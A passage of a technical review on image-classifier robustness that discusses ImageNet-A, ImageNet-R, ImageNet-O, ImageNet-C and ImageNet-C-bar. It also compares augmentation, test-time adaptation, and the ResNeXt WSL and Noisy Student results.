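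Suppose the filter network misclassifies 110 of 1,000 photographs, and two other networks also misclassify 110 each. The first shares 100 of its mistakes with the filter network, so it gets 10 of the 110 filtered images right and scores 9%. The second shares only 55 and scores 50%. The two are equally accurate on the full collection, so the difference in their scores is no reason to choose one over the other for that kind of photograph.

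ResNet-50's 2.17% accuracy therefore does not mean that it fails on 98% of difficult photographs, or of any other natural category. About 11% of the dragonfly downloads passed the filter, but that is not a natural error rate either. A photograph passed only if both networks failed on all ten crops with little confidence in the right class, and some that passed may have been mislabeled or unclear.

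The table of scores also gives a small hint that ImageNet-A is especially hard for models related to its filter, ResNet-50. VGG-19 with batch normalisation makes more errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary images, but it gets 58 more of the ImageNet-A photographs right. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) provides better evidence from language tasks. Researchers filtered the same test questions with several models and found that a filtered set could be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained network as the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. ImageNet-A was filtered only with ResNet-50, so its scores cannot show how another filter would change the ranking of image models.

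A curator can also make a set about as hard as they like for existing models by adjusting the strength of the filter. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, an algorithm that removes the examples that are easiest to predict. Filtering ImageNet with AFLite lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong network of the time, from 84.4% to 63.5%.

ImageNet-A becomes less difficult as networks improve beyond ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same 200 classes and found a sharp bend, or "knee", at ResNet-50. Less accurate networks scored close to chance. Among more accurate ones, each extra point on ordinary images came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2, which was not filtered to keep images that a classifier gets wrong.

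Part of that steepness is arithmetic. With 200 classes, ResNet-50 gets about 90% of the ordinary images right, so networks have only about ten points left to gain on those images and nearly 98 on ImageNet-A. Any network that eventually does well on both must gain about ten points on ImageNet-A for each point it gains on ordinary images. But the bend comes from the filter, and it also appears in a larger collection of models. Of the 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 801 scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored near zero on ImageNet-A, and above 80% the scores rose rapidly.

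Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtration does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. They pointed to Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Models took longer to reach human scores on ImageNet-A, but HyperAI's leaderboard, *Domain Generalization On Imagenet A*, lists a top score of 94.17%, above the estimate for the graduate students.

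ImageNet-A is still useful. It showed that a whole generation of networks can misclassify clear, unaltered photographs, and its steep rise in accuracy among strong models separates those that score about the same on ordinary images. A rise from 2% to 20% means that a network has stopped making many of ResNet-50's mistakes, but not necessarily that it makes fewer mistakes of its own. A difference between 1.8% and 2.2% means very little.

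### ImageNet-R

ImageNet's organisers told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues instead gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures, plush toys and scenes from video games.

Most of the images in ImageNet-R came from Flickr searches that combined a class name with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the results that showed the named class, using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface. Graduate students then checked the images and removed those with wrong or multiple labels.

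The team also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an earlier set with drawings for all 1,000 classes, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong pictures. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch therefore share images, so a model that improves on both has not passed two independent tests.

The team chose classes partly for practical reasons; strawberries, for instance, are easier to find in art than radiators. Some classes, such as "triceratops", already had many renditions in ImageNet, so they would not have been much of a shift. As with ImageNet-A, the team wanted errors to be egregious, and they noted that annotators would struggle to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. But the published list has 31 dog breeds, including both toy and standard poodles, while ImageNet-A's list has five. Some errors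 on ImageNet-R must therefore be understandable confusions between similar breeds.

ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R is 63.9%, compared with 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The team did not select images because a classifier got them wrong, so selection did not inflate the 63.9% figure. However, the figure applies to this collection and not to art in general, because the mix of styles depends on what Flickr users had posted and which search terms the team tried.

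The likely reason for the gap is that classifiers rely on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet identify objects largely by texture and make too little use of shape. An embroidered lighthouse keeps its shape but has the texture of thread. People cope well with such changes. In 1988 Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju found that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that finding but give no human score on ImageNet-R.

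The gap also depends on the training data. Drawings are a distribution shift for a network trained only on photographs, but they may not be for one trained on pictures from social media, which can include drawings.

### Scoring over 200 classes

A standard ImageNet network produces 1,000 scores, but ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain only 200 classes. The usual rule, which *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) spells out, is to take the most probable class within the subset and ignore the other 800. If $S$ is the set of 200 classes and $z_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$ on image $x$, the prediction is

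$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k\in S}\,z_k(x)$$

Suppose a network shown a dragonfly assigns 50% probability to "damselfly" and 30% to "dragonfly". Its answer is wrong when all 1,000 classes are available. But "damselfly" is not one of ImageNet-A's classes, so under the rule the answer becomes "dragonfly" and counts as correct.

Restricting predictions to the 200-class subset can never lower a score, because a correct class that scores higher than all 999 others also scores higher than the 199 others in the subset. An evaluator who forgets the restriction will therefore report a figure that is the same or lower, and it will not be comparable with published ones.

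The rule matters even more when calculating how much a shift lowers accuracy. ResNet-50's error on ordinary images is 23.9% over all 1,000 classes but 7.9% over ImageNet-R's 200. The error is lower partly because there are fewer wrong answers available, and partly because the test leaves out images of the other 800 classes, many of which are easy to mix up. Subtracting ResNet-50's 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R from its usual 76.1% gives a loss of 40 points, but the like-for-like loss, from 92.1%, is 56 points. For this reason, the model library whose notes OpenI reproduces provides separate results on ordinary images for each set's own 200 classes.

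TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-R gives each image a label between 0 and 999, so whoever runs the test has to restrict the classifier's predictions to ImageNet-R's classes. ImageNet-A uses a different list of classes. The supplement to its paper prints ImageNet-R's list first, under the heading for ImageNet-A, and then the correct list, which begins with "stingray". Anyone who used the first list to test on ImageNet-A would rule out the right answer for many of the images.

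The restriction also makes the test a little easier than real use, where the 800 excluded classes are still possible answers.

### ImageNet-O

The ImageNet-A paper also introduced ImageNet-O, which tests whether a network is less confident about objects outside its training classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took the full ImageNet database, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 by hand, including a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops. The test mixes these with ordinary validation images from 200 classes. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes restricting the network's outputs to those 200 classes before turning them into probabilities, which affects confidence and therefore the score. The score is the area under the precision-recall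 curve, which is high when the least confident predictions are mostly on ImageNet-O images. The 200 classes supply 10,000 validation images, so random guessing scores 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, though here too the filter made a poor result likely. A more serious fault is that some ImageNet-O images do show one of the 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 images and found this in 20.2% of those they could judge, because the full database has overlapping categories such as "pickle" and "cucumber". A better network may therefore score lower because it confidently and correctly recognises a cucumber. The three researchers built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images.

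## Training experiments: augmentation, model size and adaptation

Researchers have tested ways to raise scores on the three test sets. In the most informative experiments, they change one part of the training or design of a single network, usually ResNet-50, and keep the rest as similar as possible. The change may be data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images), a larger or differently built network, more training data, or an adjustment to the network during testing.

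### Texture bias and Stylized ImageNet

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

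If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a network can do well without learning shape. The group therefore built Stylized ImageNet, which repaints every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur, so the texture no longer reveals the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

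Training on the stylized pictures alone gave an mCE of 77.3, slightly worse than the 76.7 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on stylized and ordinary pictures together gave 69.3, but further training on ordinary pictures raised it to 73.8.

Training only on stylized pictures made the network much less sensitive to corruption but also much worse at ordinary photographs, and the two effects cancelled out in its score of 77.3. In the published figures, its error rises 21 points, from 39.8% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones. The ordinary ResNet-50's error rises 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%.

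Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains to greater reliance on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the test behind that explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). In the test's mixed images, the texture fills the background as well as the object, and it carries some colour and bits of shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

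Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The group concluded that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

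However, 80% and 28% are not a fair comparison of the two cues, because by the group's own measurements this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Both groups' results suggest that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends much more on local detail than on the overall outline, and part of the dispute is about whether to call that detail texture. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone.

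### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted training images that vary a lot but still look like the original. Applying many alterations in a row gives variety but soon ruins the picture. AugMix instead blends several lightly altered versions:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in a row. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
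2. Blend the three results using random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to one.
3. Blend the result with the original, using another random weight $m$ between zero and one.

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x_{\text{orig}}+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

The procedure runs twice for each training image, and the network classifies the original and both blends. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

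$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{\text{augmix1}};\,p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises wrong answers on the original image. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three sets of class probabilities are from their average. It is zero when all three agree, so minimising it trains the network to give the same answer however the image has changed. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the JS term.

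To measure the effect of each component, the team added them one at a time when training a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. Error on corrupted images fell from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0% with random chains of operations, which accounted for most of the total improvement. Blending the chains reduced the error to 13.1%, and adding the agreement term reduced it to 11.2%.

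On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. The later ImageNet-R paper reports a drop from 76.7 to 65.3 with the same method. The baselines in both papers have a clean error of 23.9%, so two ResNet-50s with the same clean error can differ by almost four points of mCE. A gap of that size between results from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better.

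### DeepAugment

In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a network that outputs another picture. DeepAugment alters this network while the network is running, for example by setting some weights to zero, flipping their signs, or changing the signals between layers. The output is usually a recognisable but distorted version of the input. They used two networks, EDSR, which enlarges small images, and CAE, which compresses images. ResNet-50 then trains on the clean pictures together with one distorted copy from each network.

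The choice of network seems not to matter much. The team also tried small, untrained networks with random weights and got an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% using EDSR and CAE.

Some of the gain in these comparisons could come from extra computation. With DeepAugment, one pass through the training data contains three times as many images, and with AugMix the network processes three versions of every image.

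### Results on the three test sets

The table shows top-1 results from the ImageNet-R paper. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Network and training | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 2.2 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| + style transfer | 25.4 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 2.0 |
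| + AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 3.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 3.9 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points and barely changed its clean error. This is strong evidence that corruption robustness can improve without better accuracy on ordinary images. The combination also lowered the ImageNet-R error by nearly 11 points, although neither method uses artworks.

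Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny worst-case changes to the pixels, made all four results worse. The adversarially trained network did worse than AlexNet on fog and contrast.

Larger models did better on all three sets. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with ResNet-50's 25.5 million, and its mCE is 7.4 points lower. With different training code, Hendrycks and colleagues got mCEs of 80.6 for ResNet-50, 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a ResNet with 500 layers. Increasing the depth tenfold therefore lowered mCE about as much as AugMix did on ResNet-50.

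Methods rank very differently on ImageNet-A. The best augmentation in the ImageNet-A paper was CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, and it reached only 7.3% accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images, gave 11.4% but barely changed the error on ImageNet-R.

Hendrycks and colleagues got larger gains on ImageNet-A by changing the architecture. Replacing ResNet-50's building blocks with Res2Net blocks raised accuracy from 2.2% to 14.6%, and the larger Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%. The ordinary ResNet-152 scored only 6.1%, so most of the gain came from the new blocks rather than the model's size.

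"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, concluded that better architectures were a promising route to robustness. This may well be true, but the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a network with a different design can score higher than ResNet-50 simply by making different mistakes.

Even training on ImageNet-A did not help. After extra training on 80% of its photographs (6,000 images), a ResNet-50 still classified fewer than 2% of the remaining ones correctly.

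### Storefronts and clothes

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R change textures, as most of these augmentations do. To test other kinds of shift, Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets, each with its own training images, in which they could change one condition at a time.

StreetView StoreFronts tests how well a network recognises 20 kinds of business, such as bakeries and dentists, in Google Street View pictures. The 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on similar pictures. It rose to about 28% on pictures from earlier years, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France, where shops and buildings look different.

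AugMix lowered the error on images from France to 55.4%, while style transfer and DeepAugment raised it to about 59%. Google kept each version of the images for only 30 days, so the team tested augmentations but not larger networks or pretraining.

In DeepFashion Remixed, a network must identify which of 13 kinds of clothing appear in a picture. The eight shifted test sets change the item's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the right labels above the wrong ones. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the training conditions and averaged 55.1 under the shifts. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised these to 80.8 and 58.3, the best result on each, but the gap stayed at 22.5 points. Random Erasure deletes rectangles from training pictures, which should help with hidden clothes, but it raised the score on heavily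 hidden items only from 41.2 to 42.6, less than style transfer did.

The paper summarizes its experiments in a table it calls "highly simplified". The table also covers Real Blurry Images (1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr) and self-attention (extra components that help a network relate distant parts of an image).

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
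|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | No clear help | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Helps | Helps | Helps | No clear help | No clear help | Not tested |
| Diverse augmentation | Helps | Helps | No clear help | Helps | No clear help | No clear help |
| Pretraining | Helps | Helps | Helps | No clear help | No clear help | Not tested |

No method helps on every test set, so a gain on one is weak evidence that a network is robust in general. How much pretraining helps on ImageNet-R depends on the pretraining data. A model pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures did far better on it, possibly because those pictures include drawings and toys.

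The same method can also help by very different amounts on different tests. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%, but cut its error on real blurry photographs only from 58.7% to 51.7%. Researchers went on to argue at length about whether simulated damage is a good stand-in for natural shifts.

### ImageNet-C-bar: corruptions unlike the training images

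Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept ImageNet-C's corruptions out of training. The AugMix team dropped the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations and used no noise or blur. The ImageNet-R paper describes the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment as "disjoint" from the test corruptions. The 2021 thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* repeats this description.

Mintun and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that an alteration can resemble a corruption without being the same operation, as AugMix's blended shifts resemble a blur. The ImageNet-C scores for individual corruptions are consistent with their objection. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error by 19 points on motion blur and 16 on zoom blur, but by only about one on fog.

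To see how much of the gain carries over, they wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten whose effects on a network's internal features were least like those in ImageNet-C. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), includes coloured plasma patterns, checkerboards, wave patterns and sparkles. They set the severities so that the two sets would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentations performed.

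The table gives plain average error, with each method's improvement over ordinary training in brackets.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 (5.7) | 55.8 (1.9) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 (8.8) | 56.6 (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2 (8.9) | 52.4 (5.3) |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 (11.5) | 51.0 (6.7) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 (17.1) | 48.3 (9.4) |

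On ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all of its advantage. AugMix and DeepAugment kept a little over half of theirs. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, and three of them did better on the new set, so it is not simply harder.

The remaining gains vary by corruption. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only 2.4 on dark sparkles, so a different choice of ten corruptions could have given a noticeably different average.

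AugMix and DeepAugment don't use the operations that generate ImageNet-C's corruptions, but that doesn't answer the objection that their augmentations resemble those corruptions. Their gains on ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-R are a better defence. Together, the results suggest that roughly half of their ImageNet-C gain is specific to corruptions like those in the benchmark.

Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one group of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar group. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions do not suit this split well because they are too similar to the other 15.

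### Adapting to the test images

A network can also improve without any change to its training. Most CNNs of this period use batch normalisation, which subtracts each internal feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. These statistics come from the current batch of images during training, but at test time the network uses fixed values saved from the training set. Fog or noise shifts the features, so the saved values no longer match them and every later layer gets badly scaled input.

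Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated the statistics from the corrupted test images, without using their labels. With few images the new estimates are unreliable, so they mixed them with the saved ones:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the saved mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean over $n$ test images, and $N$ controls the weight of the saved mean. The variance follows the same rule. With $N=16$ and a single test image, the test image's statistics have a weight of only 1/17.

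This adaptation lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image at a time, 65.0 with batches of eight and 62.2 with all the images of each corruption and severity. The last figure is better than AugMix's 65.3 and didn't require retraining the network. The gains add to those from augmentation, since the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix improved from 53.6 to 45.4.

Adaptation helps only when the images differ from the training data in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions within each batch, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-R, error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, but on ImageNet-A it stayed above 99%. The team infers that useful features survive in corrupted images and only need rescaling, while on ImageNet-A the network has learned the wrong features. Adaptation also made almost no difference to a model pretrained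 on billions of Instagram images.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and let the network keep learning during the test. Tent recalculates the statistics for each batch and then measures the entropy of the network's predictions:

$$H(\hat{y})=-\sum_{c}p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

The sum runs over the classes, and $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability, and on corrupted images such confident predictions are more often right. Tent therefore adjusts the network slightly on each batch to make its predictions more confident. It changes only the scale and shift parameters that follow each normalisation, which make up less than 1% of the total. On ImageNet-C this gave a plain average error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for recalculating the statistics alone.

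Adaptation risks making a network more confident in wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes later methods meant to limit such damage, including one whose developers found that learning from high-entropy images can hurt performance.

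Adaptation also changes what ImageNet-C measures. In the usual test, the network is fixed and classifies each image without information from the others. An adapted network gets many images with the same corruption at the same severity, and with Tent its answers also depend on earlier images. The score therefore depends on both the network and the test images available for adaptation.

Testing with adaptation is fair for an X-ray machine with a constant fault or a car in a long sandstorm, but much less fair for a website that receives single photographs from many cameras. Schneider and colleagues argue that the usual test underestimates robustness in cases like the first two. They suggest reporting scores with and without adaptation, which seems right because the two scores apply to different situations.

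### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare these methods, though often on small or old networks. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that AugMix lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 69.5% to 69.3%, DeepAugment to 65.1% and a style-based augmentation to 54.4%. AugMix and DeepAugment had slightly improved clean accuracy in the 2020 experiments, so that benefit seems to depend on the training set-up. In the 2025 comparison, clean accuracy was only weakly linked to robustness.

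*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines style transfer with computer-generated training images. It compares this approach with AugMix and DeepAugment, among others, but the experiments use datasets of small images and mostly a WideResNet, with a pretrained vision transformer as a further check.

Work on adaptation has moved partly to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compares adaptation methods under common conditions on CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. It separates methods that adapt to one image at a time from those that carry information over from earlier batches, which shows how much help each method gets from the test data. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but repeats the test sequences 20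 times to check whether errors build up, which a single pass can miss.

The 2020 experiments are hard to repeat cleanly with models trained on huge web collections, because those collections already include pictures with similar damage. LAION-C uses six stranger distortions, and Li and colleagues found that even GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, among the strongest general models at the time, had considerable difficulty with them.

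## The first company results: ResNeXt WSL and Noisy Student

Facebook and Google had far more images and computing power than the university groups behind the robustness tests, and in 2019 their models set records on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. An outside researcher tested Facebook's models, while Google tested its own and reported the scores in its paper's abstract, right after ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

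### Facebook's Instagram models

ResNeXt WSL is a family of networks that Facebook pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, using tags as labels. WSL stands for weakly supervised learning, which is training on labels that are plentiful but often wrong. Facebook then trained the networks further on ImageNet and released them.

Emin Orhan of New York University posted robustness tests of these networks on 17 July 2019, the day after the ImageNet-A paper appeared. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compared four of them with a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet. The smallest Instagram network has the same architecture as that model. The others are wider, and the largest has 829 million parameters. The table gives the figures from Orhan's final version, dated December 2019.

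| ResNeXt-101 version | Instagram pretraining | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×8d | No | 79.3 | 10.2 | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
| 32×8d | Yes | 82.2 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |
| 32×16d | Yes | 84.2 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
| 32×32d | Yes | 85.1 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| 32×48d | Yes | 85.4 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

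The two 32×8d networks come closest to a controlled experiment because they share an architecture. Instagram pretraining lowered the mCE by 15 points and more than quadrupled accuracy on ImageNet-A. Orhan attributes the whole difference to the training data. That is probably close to correct, although the "data" includes the tags as well as the pictures, and Facebook's training settings may also have differed.

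Adding Instagram pictures to the 32×8d network's training cut ordinary error by 14% and the mCE by 22%. Widening that network to the largest size then cut ordinary error by 18% but the mCE by only 12%, and the relative mCE hardly changed. The Instagram pictures seem to have helped specifically with corruption, while the extra width mostly made the networks better classifiers. The flip rate is an exception, because it fell more with width than with the new data.

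Orhan pointed out that the gains on the robustness sets were much larger than the gains in ImageNet accuracy, and suggested that these sets had become the more useful measure of progress. From the first network in the table to the last, accuracy rose by 6 points while the mCE fell by 21. But the mCE started higher than the ImageNet error, and the two fell by almost the same proportion, 31% and 29%. The proportional drop was much larger on ImageNet-A, where error fell by 57%.

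Hendrycks and colleagues later matched the largest network's mCE using DeepAugment and AugMix instead of Instagram pictures, but their accuracy on ImageNet-A was far lower.

Orhan also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method changes the pixels in small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, and keeps the total change within a set limit. After ten steps, the ImageNet-only network classified no images correctly, while the Instagram networks still classified between 30% and 41% correctly. After 50 steps, the Instagram networks' accuracy fell to 0.3% or less. A ResNet-152 with adversarial training still classified 47.9% of the images correctly.

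Ford and colleagues had argued that errors under random noise and under attack come from the same weakness, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. Orhan took the ten-step results as support for this view. That support is rather weak, because the Instagram networks' advantage had almost vanished at 50 steps.

### How Noisy Student works

Google's model followed in November 2019. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, wanted to learn from pictures without labels, which are easier to collect than labelled ones. In their method, one network labels the pictures from which the next one learns:

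1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet's labelled images. The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7, with 66 million parameters.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled pictures and save its predictions as pseudo-labels. Each pseudo-label is a full set of class probabilities, such as 70% dragonfly, 20% damselfly and small amounts for everything else.
3. Train a second network, the student, on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pictures together, with noise that makes the task harder. The student was an EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters.
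4. Use the student as the new teacher and go back to step 2.

In step 3, the student's parameters $\theta$ minimise the sum of two average losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f^{\text{noised}}(x_i,\theta)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\tilde{y}_i,f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde{x}_i,\theta)\big)$$

The first average runs over $n$ labelled images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and the second over $m$ unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$ with pseudo-labels $\tilde{y}_i$. The loss $\ell$ penalises predictions that differ from the label.

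The noise comes from three sources. RandAugment applies two random alterations to each picture, dropout switches off random units in the final layer, and stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. The teacher labels clean pictures with dropout and stochastic depth turned off. The student is therefore trained to give a distorted picture the same label that the teacher gave the clean one, much as AugMix trains a network to make similar predictions for altered copies of the same picture.

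Without noise, a student could just copy its teacher. To measure the effect of noise, the team used an EfficientNet-B5 that scored 84.0% on ImageNet as the teacher of another B5. The student reached 85.1% with all the noise and 84.3% without noise on the unlabelled pictures. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered the student's score to 84.4%.

The unlabelled pictures came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million. The team ignored JFT's own labels and removed ImageNet's validation images, on which ImageNet-C is based. A small network then guessed a class for each remaining picture. The team kept pictures whose guess had a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class, and duplicated pictures in classes that had fewer. The resulting training set had 130 million pictures, 81 million of them unique. The "300M unlabeled images" in the abstract are the original pool.

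Xie and colleagues trained three EfficientNet-L2 students in succession, reaching 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Training an EfficientNet-L2 could take six days on 2,048 cores of Google's chips.

### The results and the control

In the abstract of the final version, Xie and colleagues compare Noisy Student with the previous best results. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 88.4% and ImageNet-A accuracy from 61.0% to 83.7%. It also reduced the mCE from 45.7 to 28.3 and the flip rate from 27.8 to 12.2.

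The previous best results come from two versions of Facebook's largest network. The one adapted to a higher test resolution scored the 86.4% on ImageNet, and the original, which scored 85.4% there, had the other three results. According to the abstract, the older work used 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, but Orhan puts the number at about one billion for the released networks. On Orhan's figure, Google's pool was about a third as large as Facebook's, rather than the tenth implied by the abstract.

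The comparison also mixes image sizes. Orhan's figures are for the 224-pixel edition of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, while Noisy Student's headline figures are for the 299-pixel edition. Xie and colleagues report results at both sizes for their own networks, including an EfficientNet-L2 trained without Noisy Student.

| Measure | Facebook's ResNeXt WSL (32×48d) | EfficientNet-L2 without Noisy Student | EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student |
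|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | 61.0 | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| mCE, 224 pixels | 45.7 | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| mCE, 299 pixels | – | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| Mean flip rate, 224 pixels | 27.8 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
| Mean flip rate, 299 pixels | – | 23.7 | 12.2 |

At the same image size, Noisy Student still has a much lower mCE on ImageNet-C than Facebook's network (30.0 against 45.7). But larger images alone lowered the mCE of the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 by five points, which moved it from slightly behind Facebook's network to slightly ahead.

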